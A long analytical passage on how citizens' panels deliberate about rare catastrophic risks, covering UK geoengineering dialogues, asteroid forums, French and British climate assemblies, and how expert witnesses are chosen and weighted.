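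Participants shared some of that worry and also asked good questions about the research itself. One thought it a waste of money to test a delivery system before anyone knew whether the particles would work. Others doubted that a test at 1 kilometre could reveal much about conditions at 20. Some asked how anyone would trace the cause if something went wrong after full deployment, a serious problem because droughts and floods also happen without geoengineering.

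Whether research makes the world safer depends on how it changes the chance that somebody uses aerosols and the chance that using them ends in catastrophe. The workshops did not ask people to estimate either effect. Suppose that without research there is a 10% chance that somebody eventually uses aerosols, and a 10% chance that using them ends in catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. If research halves the chance of a deployment going wrong but makes deployment one and a half times as likely, the risk falls to 0.75%. If research brings the same improvement in safety but instead makes deployment three times as likely, the risk rises to 1.5%. These figures leave out any climate damage that the aerosols would prevent. Supporters and opponents of research could agree completely about the dangers of aerosols and still disagree about the trial, because they expect it to have different consequences.

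The trial never took place, despite the participants' support.

### The dialogue of 2025

NERC held another dialogue in September and October 2025, fifteen years after its first. In three online workshops and one in person, 52 people from across Britain and Northern Ireland spent more than 17 hours taking part. Organisers recruited them from people who had volunteered for earlier panels but had not been selected. They also tried to include at least two people in each location who were less concerned about climate change.

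Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the dialogue, guarded against the recency effect by going back over everything participants had heard. It did this at the third workshop, before they drew their conclusions.

The choice of speakers is more open to criticism. NERC was spending £10.5 million on four computer-modelling projects on solar geoengineering, and the leaders of all four spoke to participants. So did a member of NERC's staff and someone from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body with its own, larger programme. One of the project leaders also sat on the oversight group, which helped shape the materials. These people knew the subject well, but they had a stake in the question of whether research should continue.

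Noble (2026), in *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds*, says that the specialists who spoke included some who publicly oppose such research. Noble was writing for a Cambridge centre whose director of research is one of the project leaders, but participants also remarked on how often the experts disagreed. One participant was still undecided at the end, partly because the scientists did not agree, while another said that hearing from a scientist who did the research "turned my whole mind in favour of it".

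Participants strongly supported research with computer models, had mixed views on outdoor experiments, and were wary of deployment. Most saw deployment as a last resort, and only a few ruled it out completely. Hopkins Van Mil did not publish a vote and reports these views in words such as "many" and "some", so the size of the majorities is unclear.

Modelling was also easy for participants to support. A computer model cannot cause a drought, and NERC had announced the dialogue alongside the funding, so participants were not deciding whether the four projects would happen. ARIA's £56.8 million programme, which allows small outdoor experiments, presented a harder choice. The dialogue did not examine those experiments in depth, and Hopkins Van Mil recommends a further dialogue to do so.

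The "natural" framing also recurred. The glossary for participants described volcanic eruptions as "natural analogues", and one of NERC's four projects studies them. One participant was reassured that nature already cools the planet this way. People preferred adding sea salt to clouds over putting sulphates in the stratosphere, and wanted any deployment to start with the most natural and least invasive method.

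### Can a last resort wait?

Before any deployment, participants wanted a full understanding of the risks, a global system of governance, and emissions cuts by any country that took part. Each condition is reasonable, but together they are hard to reconcile with deployment as an emergency measure, because a government facing a sudden crisis would have little time to negotiate a treaty or finish the research. If participants meant their conditions seriously, most of the work would have to happen long before anyone knew whether there would be an emergency.

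There is little governance to build on so far. Slides from CSPO (2026), a science policy centre at Arizona State University, describe a platform with a public register of research plans and funding, but joining is voluntary.

Solar geoengineering can also serve as a last resort only if it still works when it is needed. At a workshop summarised by ARIA (2025), specialists listed several questions they could not yet answer, including whether it could stop a tipping point that had already begun and whether there was a stage at which it would be too late. If there is such a stage, keeping solar geoengineering in reserve might mean using it too late to help. A panel that favours a last resort should hear experts argue about this, since the value of waiting depends on it.

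Participants' first principle for research was to do no harm to people or the environment, and some applied it to deployment too. Taken literally, it would rule out a programme that saved millions of people from extreme heat but caused a drought elsewhere. Some participants saw this problem and wanted to compare the risks of acting with those of not acting. One participant in Exeter asked whether there had to be no risk at all, or whether people would accept being 95% or 90% sure.

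Rare catastrophes are hard to discuss in everyday terms. Being 95% sure that nothing will go wrong leaves a 1 in 20 chance that something will, and most people would want much better odds before risking a disaster that affected the whole planet. "95% sure" and "99.99% sure" sound similar, but the second leaves a risk 500 times smaller. An organiser could help by expressing both as chances of disaster, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000.

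### People who already live with the heat

British panels have repeatedly reached similar conclusions. Hopkins Van Mil cites a 2013 analysis of public discussions by Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski, which also found that people would accept solar geoengineering only under very specific conditions. This is some evidence that the conclusion does not depend on one set of witnesses, but all these panels drew their participants from the same country and relied on an overlapping circle of British researchers. Nick Pidgeon, for example, was on the steering group in 2010, ran the SPICE workshops and sat on the oversight group in 2025.

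Opinion may differ elsewhere. SRM360's *UK Public Dialogue Finds Support for SRM Research, With Reservations* describes focus groups in Bangladesh in which some people were enthusiastic, especially those whose livelihoods were already threatened by heat and long dry spells. It also cites a survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries that found greater support for climate-intervention technologies in the global South than in the North.

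These people had not gone through a process like the British one, which might change their views. Even then, they might reach a different verdict from the same evidence, because a British participant compares the risks of aerosols with a future that is worrying but mostly bearable, while a farmer whose crops are already failing compares them with something much worse. The farmer may also have more to lose if rainfall shifts. A British panel can demand an equal say for poorer countries, as the 2025 participants did, but it can't predict what those countries would conclude.

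### Asteroids, where the experts mostly agree

In 2014 NASA held public forums on a different planetary risk, asteroids. Maschke and Gusmano report in *Regulating Gene Editing in the Wild* that 183 people took part, in Phoenix and Boston, and that they broadly resembled the populations of those cities. Participants discussed how to detect asteroids, defend the Earth from them and change their orbits, as well as the exploration of Mars. NASA wanted their views while it was still making early engineering decisions.

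ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and non-profit organisations, ran the forums. NASA's managers worked closely with ECAST on the themes and content, so here too the sponsor helped decide what participants learned. The sponsor's influence probably mattered less in this case, because there was less content it could slant.

Large asteroid strikes are among the rarest and most destructive disasters in this field, but experts largely agree on how to estimate their probability. Astronomers search the sky for asteroids, calculate their orbits, and compare the results with the crater record. Suppose they conclude that an asteroid big enough to kill a billion people arrives once every 500,000 years on average. The chance of one in the next century is then 1 in 5,000, and the expected number of deaths is 200,000. A defence programme that prevented half of such strikes would save an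 average of 100,000 lives over that century. Panel members can debate whether that is worth the cost without first having to resolve a disagreement among astronomers.

Solar geoengineering has no equivalent of the crater record. Volcanic eruptions provide some evidence about the cooling, but the chance of termination shock depends largely on whether governments would keep a programme going through wars, recessions and changes of leader. Climate scientists have no special ability to make that political forecast. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives answers that differ a hundredfold.

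The contrast suggests that disagreement causes panels more trouble than rarity does, but it does not prove this, because the two subjects differ in other ways. Nobody profits from an asteroid impact or advocates one, and doing nothing about asteroids does not set countries against each other. However, a partly successful deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another, which would raise the same questions about consent as a shift in rainfall caused by solar geoengineering.

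Researchers could separate the effects of rarity and expert disagreement by giving similar panels the same imaginary disaster with different testimony. One panel would hear experts agree that the chance is 1 in 5,000. Another would hear one expert say 1 in 2,500 and a second say 1 in 500,000, which average to almost exactly 1 in 5,000. If the panels gave different advice, the disagreement would explain it, since the disaster would be just as large and its average estimated chance nearly identical.

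## Climate assemblies: agreed danger, disputed remedies

In 2019 and 2020, France and Britain each convened a citizens' assembly on climate change. Neither assembly had to decide whether the danger was real, because climate scientists agree that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet and that further warming will do more harm. Experts disagree much more about remedies, such as building nuclear reactors and burying carbon dioxide underground.

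Experts also disagree about the most extreme outcomes, including tipping points. Official slides published by Carbon Brief (2022) describe what several tipping points could mean for Britain. Forest dieback or thawing permafrost would bring the expected effects of warming sooner, while a change in Atlantic currents could make Britain's climate "very different to standard projections".

Lenton (2025), in *Tipping Points*, thinks that crossing a climate tipping point would be highly likely at three or four degrees of warming. At lower levels of warming, the risk is closer to the rare catastrophic risks that other panels considered. Lenton told an audience in Westminster that crossing one of these tipping points would give London three frozen months a year and temperatures of -20°C.

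### Speakers and drafters in France

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which a planned rise in the carbon tax had helped trigger. The government asked 150 randomly chosen people how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to pass their measures "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government, but he wanted them ready to become law.

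*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports what a team of 30 social scientists found when they watched the convention and surveyed its members. A governance committee set the agenda and chose most of the speakers. Its two chairs came from think tanks, and they appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Two members of the convention also sat on the committee in rotation.

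The researchers faulted the committee for not always explaining why it had chosen a speaker or distinguishing academic experts from campaigners, and for not acting on some members' requests for particular speakers. They also found that experts on the same subject usually took turns and could not challenge each other. Members therefore could not see whose objections went unanswered, which Goldman thinks is one of the few aids a novice has.

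The committee also appointed 19 technical advisers and six legal advisers. Members worked in five groups, on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. Between sessions, facilitators compiled each group's ideas, the technical advisers assessed them, and the legal advisers rewrote them in legal terms. The members revised the new versions at the next session. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier assembly that had this kind of legal help. The members' final report was 460 pages long and contained 149 measures.

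Working this closely gave the advisers many chances to change a proposal. The researchers saw some advisers push measures too hard or discard others, and the facilitators intervened only sometimes. One of the committee's chairs also spoke as an expert.

When the researchers surveyed members at the final session, 92% of the 65 who replied named the outside speakers among their most important sources, and 74% named the technical advisers. But members mostly credited experts with refining their ideas. Nearly twice as many said that outside speakers had helped clarify their intentions as said that speakers had proposed measures they hadn't thought of. Fewer than half of the members answered the survey, and people don't always remember where they got an idea.

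The proposals are better evidence of the experts' influence. Giraudet and colleagues thought the measures on buildings and European farm policy closely followed the experts' views, while those on speed limits and the food industry were fairly far from what most experts had suggested. Members may have relied on their advisers most where the existing rules were hardest for outsiders to understand.

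The members got too little expert help on one important question, whether the measures would meet the 40% target. The technical advisers rated the effect of each group of measures only roughly, from low to high, and members saw the ratings just days before they voted. Nobody estimated the effect of the whole package, so the members approved it without knowing whether it would be enough.

### Britain's expert leads

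Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, meaning it would add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removed. The assembly's 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. The organisers set a quota for attitudes to climate change as well as the usual demographic ones. The French organisers had no quota for attitudes, and their members were more concerned about the environment than the public was.

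Four "expert leads" helped shape the evidence. Chris Stark came from the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the government on its targets, and the others were the academics Jim Watson, Lorraine Whitmarsh and Rebecca Willis. According to Climate Assembly UK's *Weekend 1*, the leads briefed each speaker on what to cover. The assembly's *Speaker briefing* adds that the opening speakers had to send Stark their draft slides and then discuss them with him. The leads were also witnesses. Stark and Willis gave two of the four opening talks, and Watson was one of the three speakers on electricity.

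The organisers divided speakers into informants, who had to explain the range of views without giving their own, and advocates, who argued for a position. Members knew each speaker's role. But all three speakers on electricity were informants, so nobody was assigned to make the best case for or against nuclear power. Stark was the informant on removing greenhouse gases from the air, and the advocates were Bill Spence, who spoke independently, and Doug Parr of Greenpeace.

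The experts who checked the evidence corrected at least one error. In Climate Assembly UK's *Panel one*, a transcript of the first question session, the physicist Joanna Haigh says that China has decided to build no more coal-fired power stations. Stark and Watson added a note explaining that this was wrong. But a member who only heard the answer could easily have missed the correction.

### The votes on nuclear power and carbon capture

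Members voted by secret ballot on whether each technology should be part of Britain's route to net zero. Carbon capture and storage collects most of the carbon dioxide from burning a fuel and stores it underground. If the fuel is wood or crops, which took carbon dioxide from the air as they grew, the process can remove more from the atmosphere than it adds. Direct air capture uses machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air.

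| Technology | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind | 95% | 0% |
| Nuclear power | 34% | 46% |
| Fossil fuels with carbon capture | 22% | 56% |
| Planting and managing forests | 99% | 0% |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | 42% | 36% |
| Direct air capture and storage | 42% | 39% |

The other members were unsure or abstained. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* lists members' main concerns about nuclear power as cost, safety and waste. Some members considered both the size of an accident and its probability. One said that nuclear power goes "badly wrong" when it goes wrong, but that people accept other risks in daily life and "statistically nuclear isn't as bad". Others mentioned only the size, using words such as "cataclysmic". Some suggested there had been "a disaster every 10 years".

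Even if that frequency were right, it would apply to all the world's reactors together. If 400 reactors have one disaster between them every ten years, each has a 1 in 4,000 chance of a disaster in any year, or about 1.5% over 60 years of operation. A member could reasonably reject a 1.5% risk, but it is far smaller than "every 10 years" suggests, and a witness could have explained the difference in a minute.

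Members disliked fossil fuels with carbon capture because the stored gas might leak, the country would go on burning fossil fuels, and they thought better options existed. They disagreed about whether the technology worked. Some said that Norway and America had already proved it, while others thought it was nowhere near ready. Both groups were partly right. Climate Assembly UK's *Panel three* reports that a speaker had told them on the first weekend that the processes were well understood but the scale that might be needed was not.

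Members strongly preferred removal methods they saw as natural, much as people in the geoengineering forums had. Forests received 83% of first preferences. Members worried that people would treat engineered methods as a "magic solution" and make less effort to cut emissions.

A plan based on this preference may not remove enough carbon. Climate Assembly UK reports that the members' recommendations on flying and farming would leave 45 to 55 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2050. Spence, in *Being positive about going negative*, told them that removing 50 million tonnes a year would require bioenergy with carbon capture for about three quarters of it. If he was right, the other methods together would remove about 12.5 million tonnes a year, leaving a plan without bioenergy more than 30 million tonnes short.

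Some members asked how much land or money it would take to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide. An answer would have helped them check Spence's claim, but the organisers replied that the plausible costs varied too much for precise figures. Even a range could have shown whether forests alone had any chance of removing enough carbon dioxide.

Experts still disagree about how much bioenergy Britain needs. In *The role of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage*, Smith, Seddon and colleagues report on a workshop where some participants thought that using less energy could greatly reduce the need for it, while others considered large reductions unrealistic. Britain's Seventh Carbon Budget requires 40% less bioenergy with carbon capture than the Sixth. Official plans have therefore moved some way towards the assembly members' caution, but still rely on a method that fewer than half of them supported.

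### What members heard about extreme warming

The British organisers asked Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, to describe climate hazards and their "likely extent (avoiding alarmist descriptions if possible)". They had good reason to worry about alarm, since people in some of the experiments on conflicting risk estimates gave the worst figure too much weight. But a speaker who describes only the likely extent of a hazard leaves out the unlikely extremes.

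Hawkins talked about melting ice, bushfires, heatwaves and floods. He separated the effects he was confident about from less certain ones, such as migration and new diseases, but he did not mention tipping points. Haigh ran short of time in *What climate change is* and skipped the factors that strengthen or weaken the initial warming. These feedbacks are a large part of why extreme warming is possible. For example, thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gas, which causes further warming.

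Members could then ask questions. The facilitator, who had requested short answers, read out "Is there a risk of a runaway greenhouse effect?", and Hawkins replied "No." He was right if the member meant a planet so hot that its oceans boil away. But the member may have meant warming that partly feeds itself, and Hawkins did not distinguish between the two in his one-word answer.

Haigh also told members that going over two degrees was "not a question of on and off" and that things would just get worse and worse. This corrected the idea that disaster begins suddenly at two degrees, but it could also have left members thinking that the climate has no thresholds. Hawkins did tell them about one extreme, saying that the ice in Greenland and Antarctica could raise the sea by 100 metres or more, though only over a very long time. He said he expected a rise of up to a metre over the next century.

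Members may have learned more about extreme warming elsewhere. They received a written briefing on climate change, and Stark's topics for the first afternoon included the precautionary principle. But extreme warming was not among the main reasons they gave for their votes on electricity and removals. They also did not recommend reaching net zero before 2050, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, although a fear of tipping points would most obviously support an earlier date.

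That doesn't show that members considered the extremes and dismissed them. The committees had asked how to reach net zero by 2050, not whether 2050 was soon enough. Some members wanted more research into engineered removals, in case the country later needed them to "mop up" leftover emissions. The possibility of extreme warming would have strengthened this argument. If the climate responded more strongly than expected, Britain might need to remove more carbon dioxide quickly, and new forests take years to absorb much.

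In France, Valérie Masson-Delmotte gave the opening talks on climate science. She co-chaired the physical science group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. Many members said publicly that her talks had radically changed their attitude to the subject. Giraudet and colleagues don't record whether she discussed tipping points. As in Britain, the government had already set the target, and none of the five working groups was responsible for considering whether it was strict enough.

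### Did the experts steer the members?

Critics accuse climate assemblies of using hand-picked experts to lead members towards a programme that the organisers already favour. *Austria's Climate Citizen Council*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, makes this charge against an assembly that Austria's climate ministry was planning under a Green minister. It complains that the ministry had put two climate activists in charge of choosing the experts, which is a fair reason for suspicion. The post also notes that one of the organising firms had its office six houses from a Green business group, which is hardly evidence of bias. The assembly had not yet met, so neither fact could show that anyone had steered its verdict.

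The French convention provides better evidence, some of it against the charge. The governance committee had planned a special group on the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. During the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion between economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failings. One of them pointed to a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden plan to make members endorse the tax. The researchers later agreed that a few of their questions could seem biased, and rewrote them.

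The convention never returned to the subject. At the final session, 57% of those voting wanted to wait five years before even discussing an increase, and 28% were against waiting. The members had clearly defied the organisers. But members can also steer one another, as a handful did when they ended discussion of an idea that about half of those surveyed had supported, before the economists could finish.

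Leading figures on the convention's governance committee and among the officials responsible for its fairness encouraged members to put their measures to a referendum. Members refused to do this for their technical proposals, by majorities of 60% to 80%. They also made proposals the government disliked, and Macron rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a 4% tax on company dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

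These refusals don't prove that the members were independent on everything else. The organisers had them vote on 44 blocks of measures rather than individual measures, which made it harder to reject one measure without losing the others in its block. Members approved 43 of the blocks, even though each person had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures. The committee had also built the five groups around how people use energy, so the convention hardly discussed the role of nuclear power in producing it.

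Drill or Drop's *UK climate assembly rejects fossil fuels and CCS* reported that the British vote on carbon capture went against a key part of the government's strategy. The vote also went against Spence's advice, but the expert witnesses disagreed with each other, so members had not rejected expert opinion as a whole. Utility Week quotes Parr, the other advocate on removals, saying afterwards that members were right to be sceptical about storing carbon dioxide underground. The head of the carbon capture industry's association said that members had had little time to digest the detail. The organisers agree that members spent less time on electricity and removals than on most other subjects.

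The UK government continued to pursue engineered removals. Its *Independent review on greenhouse gas removals government response* describes a February 2026 agreement with California to cooperate on removing greenhouse gases. If officials had hoped the assembly would give this policy public backing, its experts had failed to secure it.

### If experts dispute the danger itself

Because experts agreed about the danger, the organisers in both countries could start from a target. The British organisers also told informants they could leave out options that would clearly miss it. When experts disagree about whether a technology is dangerous, organisers who set a target for reducing the danger have already taken a side. Climate assemblies therefore can't show how members would cope if the opening speakers contradicted each other about the size of the threat, or how organisers could choose those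 speakers fairly.

Climate assemblies show that members can work closely with experts on detailed policy and still reject some of their advice. This is encouraging for panels on disputed dangers, but it won't help members notice a risk that nobody has described to them.

The British instruction to cover likely outcomes would do much more harm on a panel about rare catastrophes. One expert might put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, yet both would agree that the likely outcome is no disaster. If both discussed only likely outcomes, the panel's members would never learn that the experts disagreed.

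Organisers could test how much it matters to leave out a topic such as tipping points. The British assembly split its members between two rooms to question the speakers. If the organisers had given one room, chosen at random, an extra talk on tipping points, they could have compared how the two groups voted on engineered removals and on whether 2050 was soon enough.

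## Who chooses the witnesses, and does it change the verdict

The panels described so far got their witnesses in very different ways. Canada's organisers mostly looked for specialists who lived nearby, South Australia's jurors voted for witnesses with stickers, and in South Korea each side put forward its own advocates. People who disliked a verdict often blamed the witness list. To know whether they were right, we would need to know who controlled the list and whether the panel would have decided differently after hearing other witnesses. An unfair list may not affect the verdict if the members have already made up their minds.

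### From the sponsor's list to the members' own

Roberts and colleagues, who studied the Scottish wind farm juries, rank five ways of choosing witnesses, starting with the least preferable:

1. The body that commissioned the panel recommends them.
2. The oversight group recommends them.
3. The members decide how witnesses should be found and selected.
4. The members choose from a menu of people who have agreed to be candidates.
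5. The members name the people they want, and the organisers approach them.

The ranking is based on the idea that members should have as much control as possible. When experts or officials pick the witnesses, they largely decide what the panel will discuss, and outsiders may suspect that the outcome was rigged. This argument concerns legitimacy and doesn't show that panels further down the list reach better verdicts.

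Some panels use methods that don't fit the ranking. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Reviews are juries that examine ballot measures on behalf of voters. Campaigners for and against each measure appear as witnesses, and in some reviews they also chose other witnesses. Böker and Elstub, two political theorists whom Roberts and colleagues cite, would let anyone give evidence. Nobody would then control who testifies, but this favours people with the time and money to turn up.

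The main objection to letting members choose witnesses is that at the start they don't know what they need to know. Someone who has never heard of termination shock can't ask for a witness on it. Members may also pick people who agree with them, and a simple vote can turn a modest leaning into a one-sided list. Suppose 60 of a panel's 100 members lean against a technology and 40 lean towards it. Each member has five votes, and there are 20 experts, ten on each side. If members vote only for experts they agree with, and each side spreads its votes evenly, each expert who opposes the technology gets 30 votes and each expert who supports it gets 20, so the ten most popular experts are all opponents.

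But organisers can overlook relevant experts too. Carson and Schecter recall a 1999 Australian panel on genetically modified food whose members asked for an ethicist. The steering committee of specialists hadn't thought of inviting one. Carson and Schecter also point out that members who wait until they understand the subject may ask for an expert too late for that person to attend.

At two energy juries in New South Wales in 2012, the organisers chose the witnesses for the first day and the jurors chose those for the second. This seems better than having either group choose them all, since the first witnesses can show jurors what evidence is missing. A majority vote is a reasonable way to decide which topics need more evidence, but a poor way to decide who speaks on each topic, because the minority needs its best witness more than the majority does.

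### Witnesses who won't come

In practice, organisers often take whoever is available. For the Scottish juries, they approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a member of the board overseeing the project because they could find nobody else. They invited several women, but none could attend. The organisers of a jury on electricity in New Brunswick, Canada, approached 34 people to get seven witnesses.

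*Experts and evidence in public decision making* (Roberts and Lightbody, 2017) reviewed ten projects on energy and the environment and found that recruitment went better when jurors had named the witnesses they wanted. Perhaps people find it harder to turn down an invitation from the jurors themselves. But South Australia's first jury chose from a list of 85 people who had already made submissions to the Royal Commission and were probably keener than most to take part.

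Experts can also refuse to take part as a tactic. In 2000, an Australian jury considered whether to put a refundable deposit on drink containers. Speakers from the drinks and packaging industries withdrew at the last moment. The organisers then told the experts who favoured deposits to stay away as well, and gave the jurors a library of written information instead. That kept the evidence balanced, but the jurors lost the chance to question anyone.

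Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, explains why boycotting an expert meeting can be rational. He was one of four lawyers at the Asilomar conference of 1975, where more than 130 scientists met in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should resume. The most vocal scientific opponents of the research sent an open letter instead of attending. Dworkin argues that if they had gone and lost, their presence would have given the result moral authority. He concludes that staying away was their only practical course unless they thought they could block the conference's statement or turn it against the research.

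If the organisers of a lay panel cancel whenever one side pulls out, each side has a veto. If they carry on, members may never hear that side's arguments, as probably happened in South Korea's deliberation on spent fuel. One remedy is to have someone else present the absent side's published case and answer questions on it, although a stand-in will rarely defend it as hard as a believer would.

### Experiments that changed the experts

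The best way to find out whether witnesses affect the verdict is to give similar panels different witnesses. Nobody appears to have done this with experts who openly contradict each other about a catastrophe, but two exercises come fairly close to testing parts of the question.

The larger one is in Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*. Nesta, a British research foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services. Everyone watched the same nine short animated videos, which experts had helped make and others checked for balance. In half the workshops, participants could also question an independent AI expert.

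The expert made almost no difference. Participants rated the quality of the discussion at about 4.76 out of 5 either way. Their answers to five statements, on topics such as trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it, rose by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They enjoyed the workshops with an expert slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Expert evidence may still matter despite this result, because every participant had seen the videos. Nesta had researched what people would want to ask and answered many of those questions in the videos. If the videos caused most of the shift in attitudes, the people who wrote and checked them had far more influence than the expert in the room. A sponsor who lets members choose every live witness, but writes the briefing itself, may have given up very little control. Nesta notes that a live session might matter more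 when experts disagree.

The smaller exercise was an online panel on COVID-19 restrictions, held in Finland in March 2021. The organisers divided 70 people into two groups. On the Saturday, one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned two health experts. On the Sunday, the groups swapped experts. The health experts were more worried about people ignoring the rules, while the law professor and the sociologist were more worried about basic rights and inequality.

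By Saturday evening, the two groups had heard entirely different experts, yet their overall support for restrictions had changed by nearly the same amount, with a difference of less than one point on a 50-point scale. The experts did seem to matter on the question of whether to issue binding orders or recommendations. The group that heard the health experts moved towards binding orders, then moved back on Sunday after hearing the other pair. If that panel had ended on Saturday, it would have given different advice on this point.

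With only 35 people in each group, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The experts also differed mainly in emphasis, and the members wrote their own questions and heard no lectures. A witness who gave a prepared talk and an estimate a thousand times higher than the next witness's might have had a much bigger effect.

### The same five witnesses in two towns

In the Scottish wind farm juries, by contrast, nearly the same witnesses spoke to different juries. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) surveyed the 47 jurors four times for *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*. The table gives their average support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

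| Town | Local wind farm | Start | After the witnesses | Start of second day | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | Proposed | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | Operating | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Across all three juries, nearly 80% of the fall in support came on the day the witnesses testified. Jurors also talked to each other that day, and they knew they would have to defend their views later, so the testimony was not the only possible cause. Thompson and colleagues note that in Ireland in 2011, people who received a panel's information packs but did not deliberate changed their minds less than the panel's members did.

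The Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries heard the same five witnesses, but support fell by 7 points in Helensburgh and by about 1 in Aberfeldy. In Coldstream, two of the five witnesses were different, and the jurors' views moved about as much as in Aberfeldy. In this case, changing the jurors made much more difference than changing two of the witnesses.

It is hard to say why Helensburgh was different. Its jury had only 14 members, ten of them men. The recruiters found that most of the people who failed to turn up were moderate supporters of wind energy, and the one juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". The jurors' opinions also became much more alike on the day the witnesses spoke, which would fit group polarisation. A nuclear submarine base was a major local employer, so one witness's argument for nuclear power may have been more persuasive there than elsewhere.

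The witness list was balanced, with two witnesses for wind farms, two against and one neutral, yet average support fell in every town. Thompson and colleagues suggest that support fell because jurors discovered the subject was more complicated than they had thought. That is a reasonable explanation, but with so few juries, the opponents may also have been better speakers. The overall fall on the first day was highly significant when the researchers treated each juror as independent, but only marginally significant when they allowed for jurors in the same town influencing each other. Three towns are too few to make the second analysis reliable.

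When Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses, each considered their own evidence sound and the others' evidence doubtful. Jurors and other witnesses questioned whether the "neutral" witness was neutral, and one witness complained that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". Three thought the organisers should have screened the evidence beforehand, but no witness had sent slides in advance when the organisers asked for them.

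Four of the seven witnesses also doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time available. Most said they probably wouldn't do it again, whereas 97% of the jurors were willing to. If disinterested experts drop out after one bad experience, organisers will increasingly depend on people whose employers want them there. All three witnesses who supported wind farms already worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

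### Evidence from many panels

Newig, in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence what panels discuss and recommend. He doesn't consider this a fault in itself, since members are supposed to learn from experts. He identifies five ways this happens, and earlier cases illustrate most of them.

- Framing: experts present a subject in a particular light, as when scientists compared sulphate particles to a volcano.
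- Deference: members accept a claim because of who makes it.
- Information gaps: experts know things that members don't know to ask about, such as climate tipping points.
- Agenda-setting: somebody decides which options are open for discussion, as when the French climate convention's working groups left little room for nuclear power.
- Facilitation: the person running the session passes on, shortens or drops questions and answers.

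Only some of the influences on a panel's verdict depend on who the witnesses are. Even a perfectly balanced witness list does not broaden a narrow remit question. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* makes a similar point about Ireland's climate assembly and a Dutch online exercise in which more than 10,000 people compared policies. It found that in both exercises, the setting and the way organisers staged and scripted expertise helped to open up some options and close off others.

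Newig found these influences strongest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or organisers chose a narrow group of experts or were not open about how they chose them. Members showed more independent judgement when they had plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and protection for their autonomy. A typical panel on a rare catastrophe has a technical subject and only a few days, two of the conditions under which the influences were strongest. But panels with more time usually also have more money and better organisers, so it is hard to tell from a review of existing cases which of these made the difference.

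Researchers often can't find out how organisers chose a panel's experts. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, examined the public reports of 23 British panels on climate change held since 2019. None gave a detailed and transparent account of how the organisers identified and selected experts, or how they appointed the people overseeing the evidence. The organisers may have had good procedures that they didn't write down, but without a record nobody can compare selection methods with results or refute a critic who suspects bias.

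How witnesses are chosen might affect whether people believe the verdict, even if it doesn't change the verdict itself. The Netherlands held a climate assembly in 2025 whose members decided, as far as possible, which experts to hear. IO+'s *Citizens' Climate Assembly* (2025) reports that 175 people met over seven weekends. Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, in *The Experts the People Want*, used a survey experiment about this assembly to test whether the wider public trusts expert information more when told that the members chose it. Half of the respondents read that the members had chosen the information and the experts. The other half read only that experts had informed the members.

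That kind of trust matters to a government that wants to act on a panel's advice. But it could rise even if the members had picked a poor set of experts, since respondents read only a short description of the process. In South Australia, the plan's supporters called the witness list biased even though the jurors had more say over it than almost any other jurors have had over theirs.

### Equal time or fair shares?

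Whoever chooses the witnesses has to decide how much time to give each view. Equal time is easy to defend, but it can make a fringe view look like the opinion of half the field. Dividing time in proportion to expert opinion avoids that, but it may leave too little for a minority that happens to be right.

For a rare catastrophe, both mistakes can be very large. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, and the other five put it at 1 in 100. A panel that weighted every specialist equally would average their estimates to about 1 in 2,000.

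| What the panel hears | Average of the estimates, as members might see it |
|---|---|
| The true split, 95 to 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One witness from each side | 1 in 200 |
| The majority only | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With five dissenters among 100 experts, giving both sides equal time makes the risk look ten times too high, while leaving out the dissenters makes it look 500 times too low. Choosing witnesses in strict proportion would probably leave the dissenters out, since they would get only half a place on a panel that hears ten witnesses.

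Panels should treat a witness's speaking time and level of support as separate matters. Suppose five specialists in 100 dissent, and their estimates account for nearly all of the estimated risk. Members need enough time to understand the dissenters' argument and hear the majority challenge it, but they also need to know how few specialists agree with it. A neutral witness could present a survey of the field before the two sides speak.

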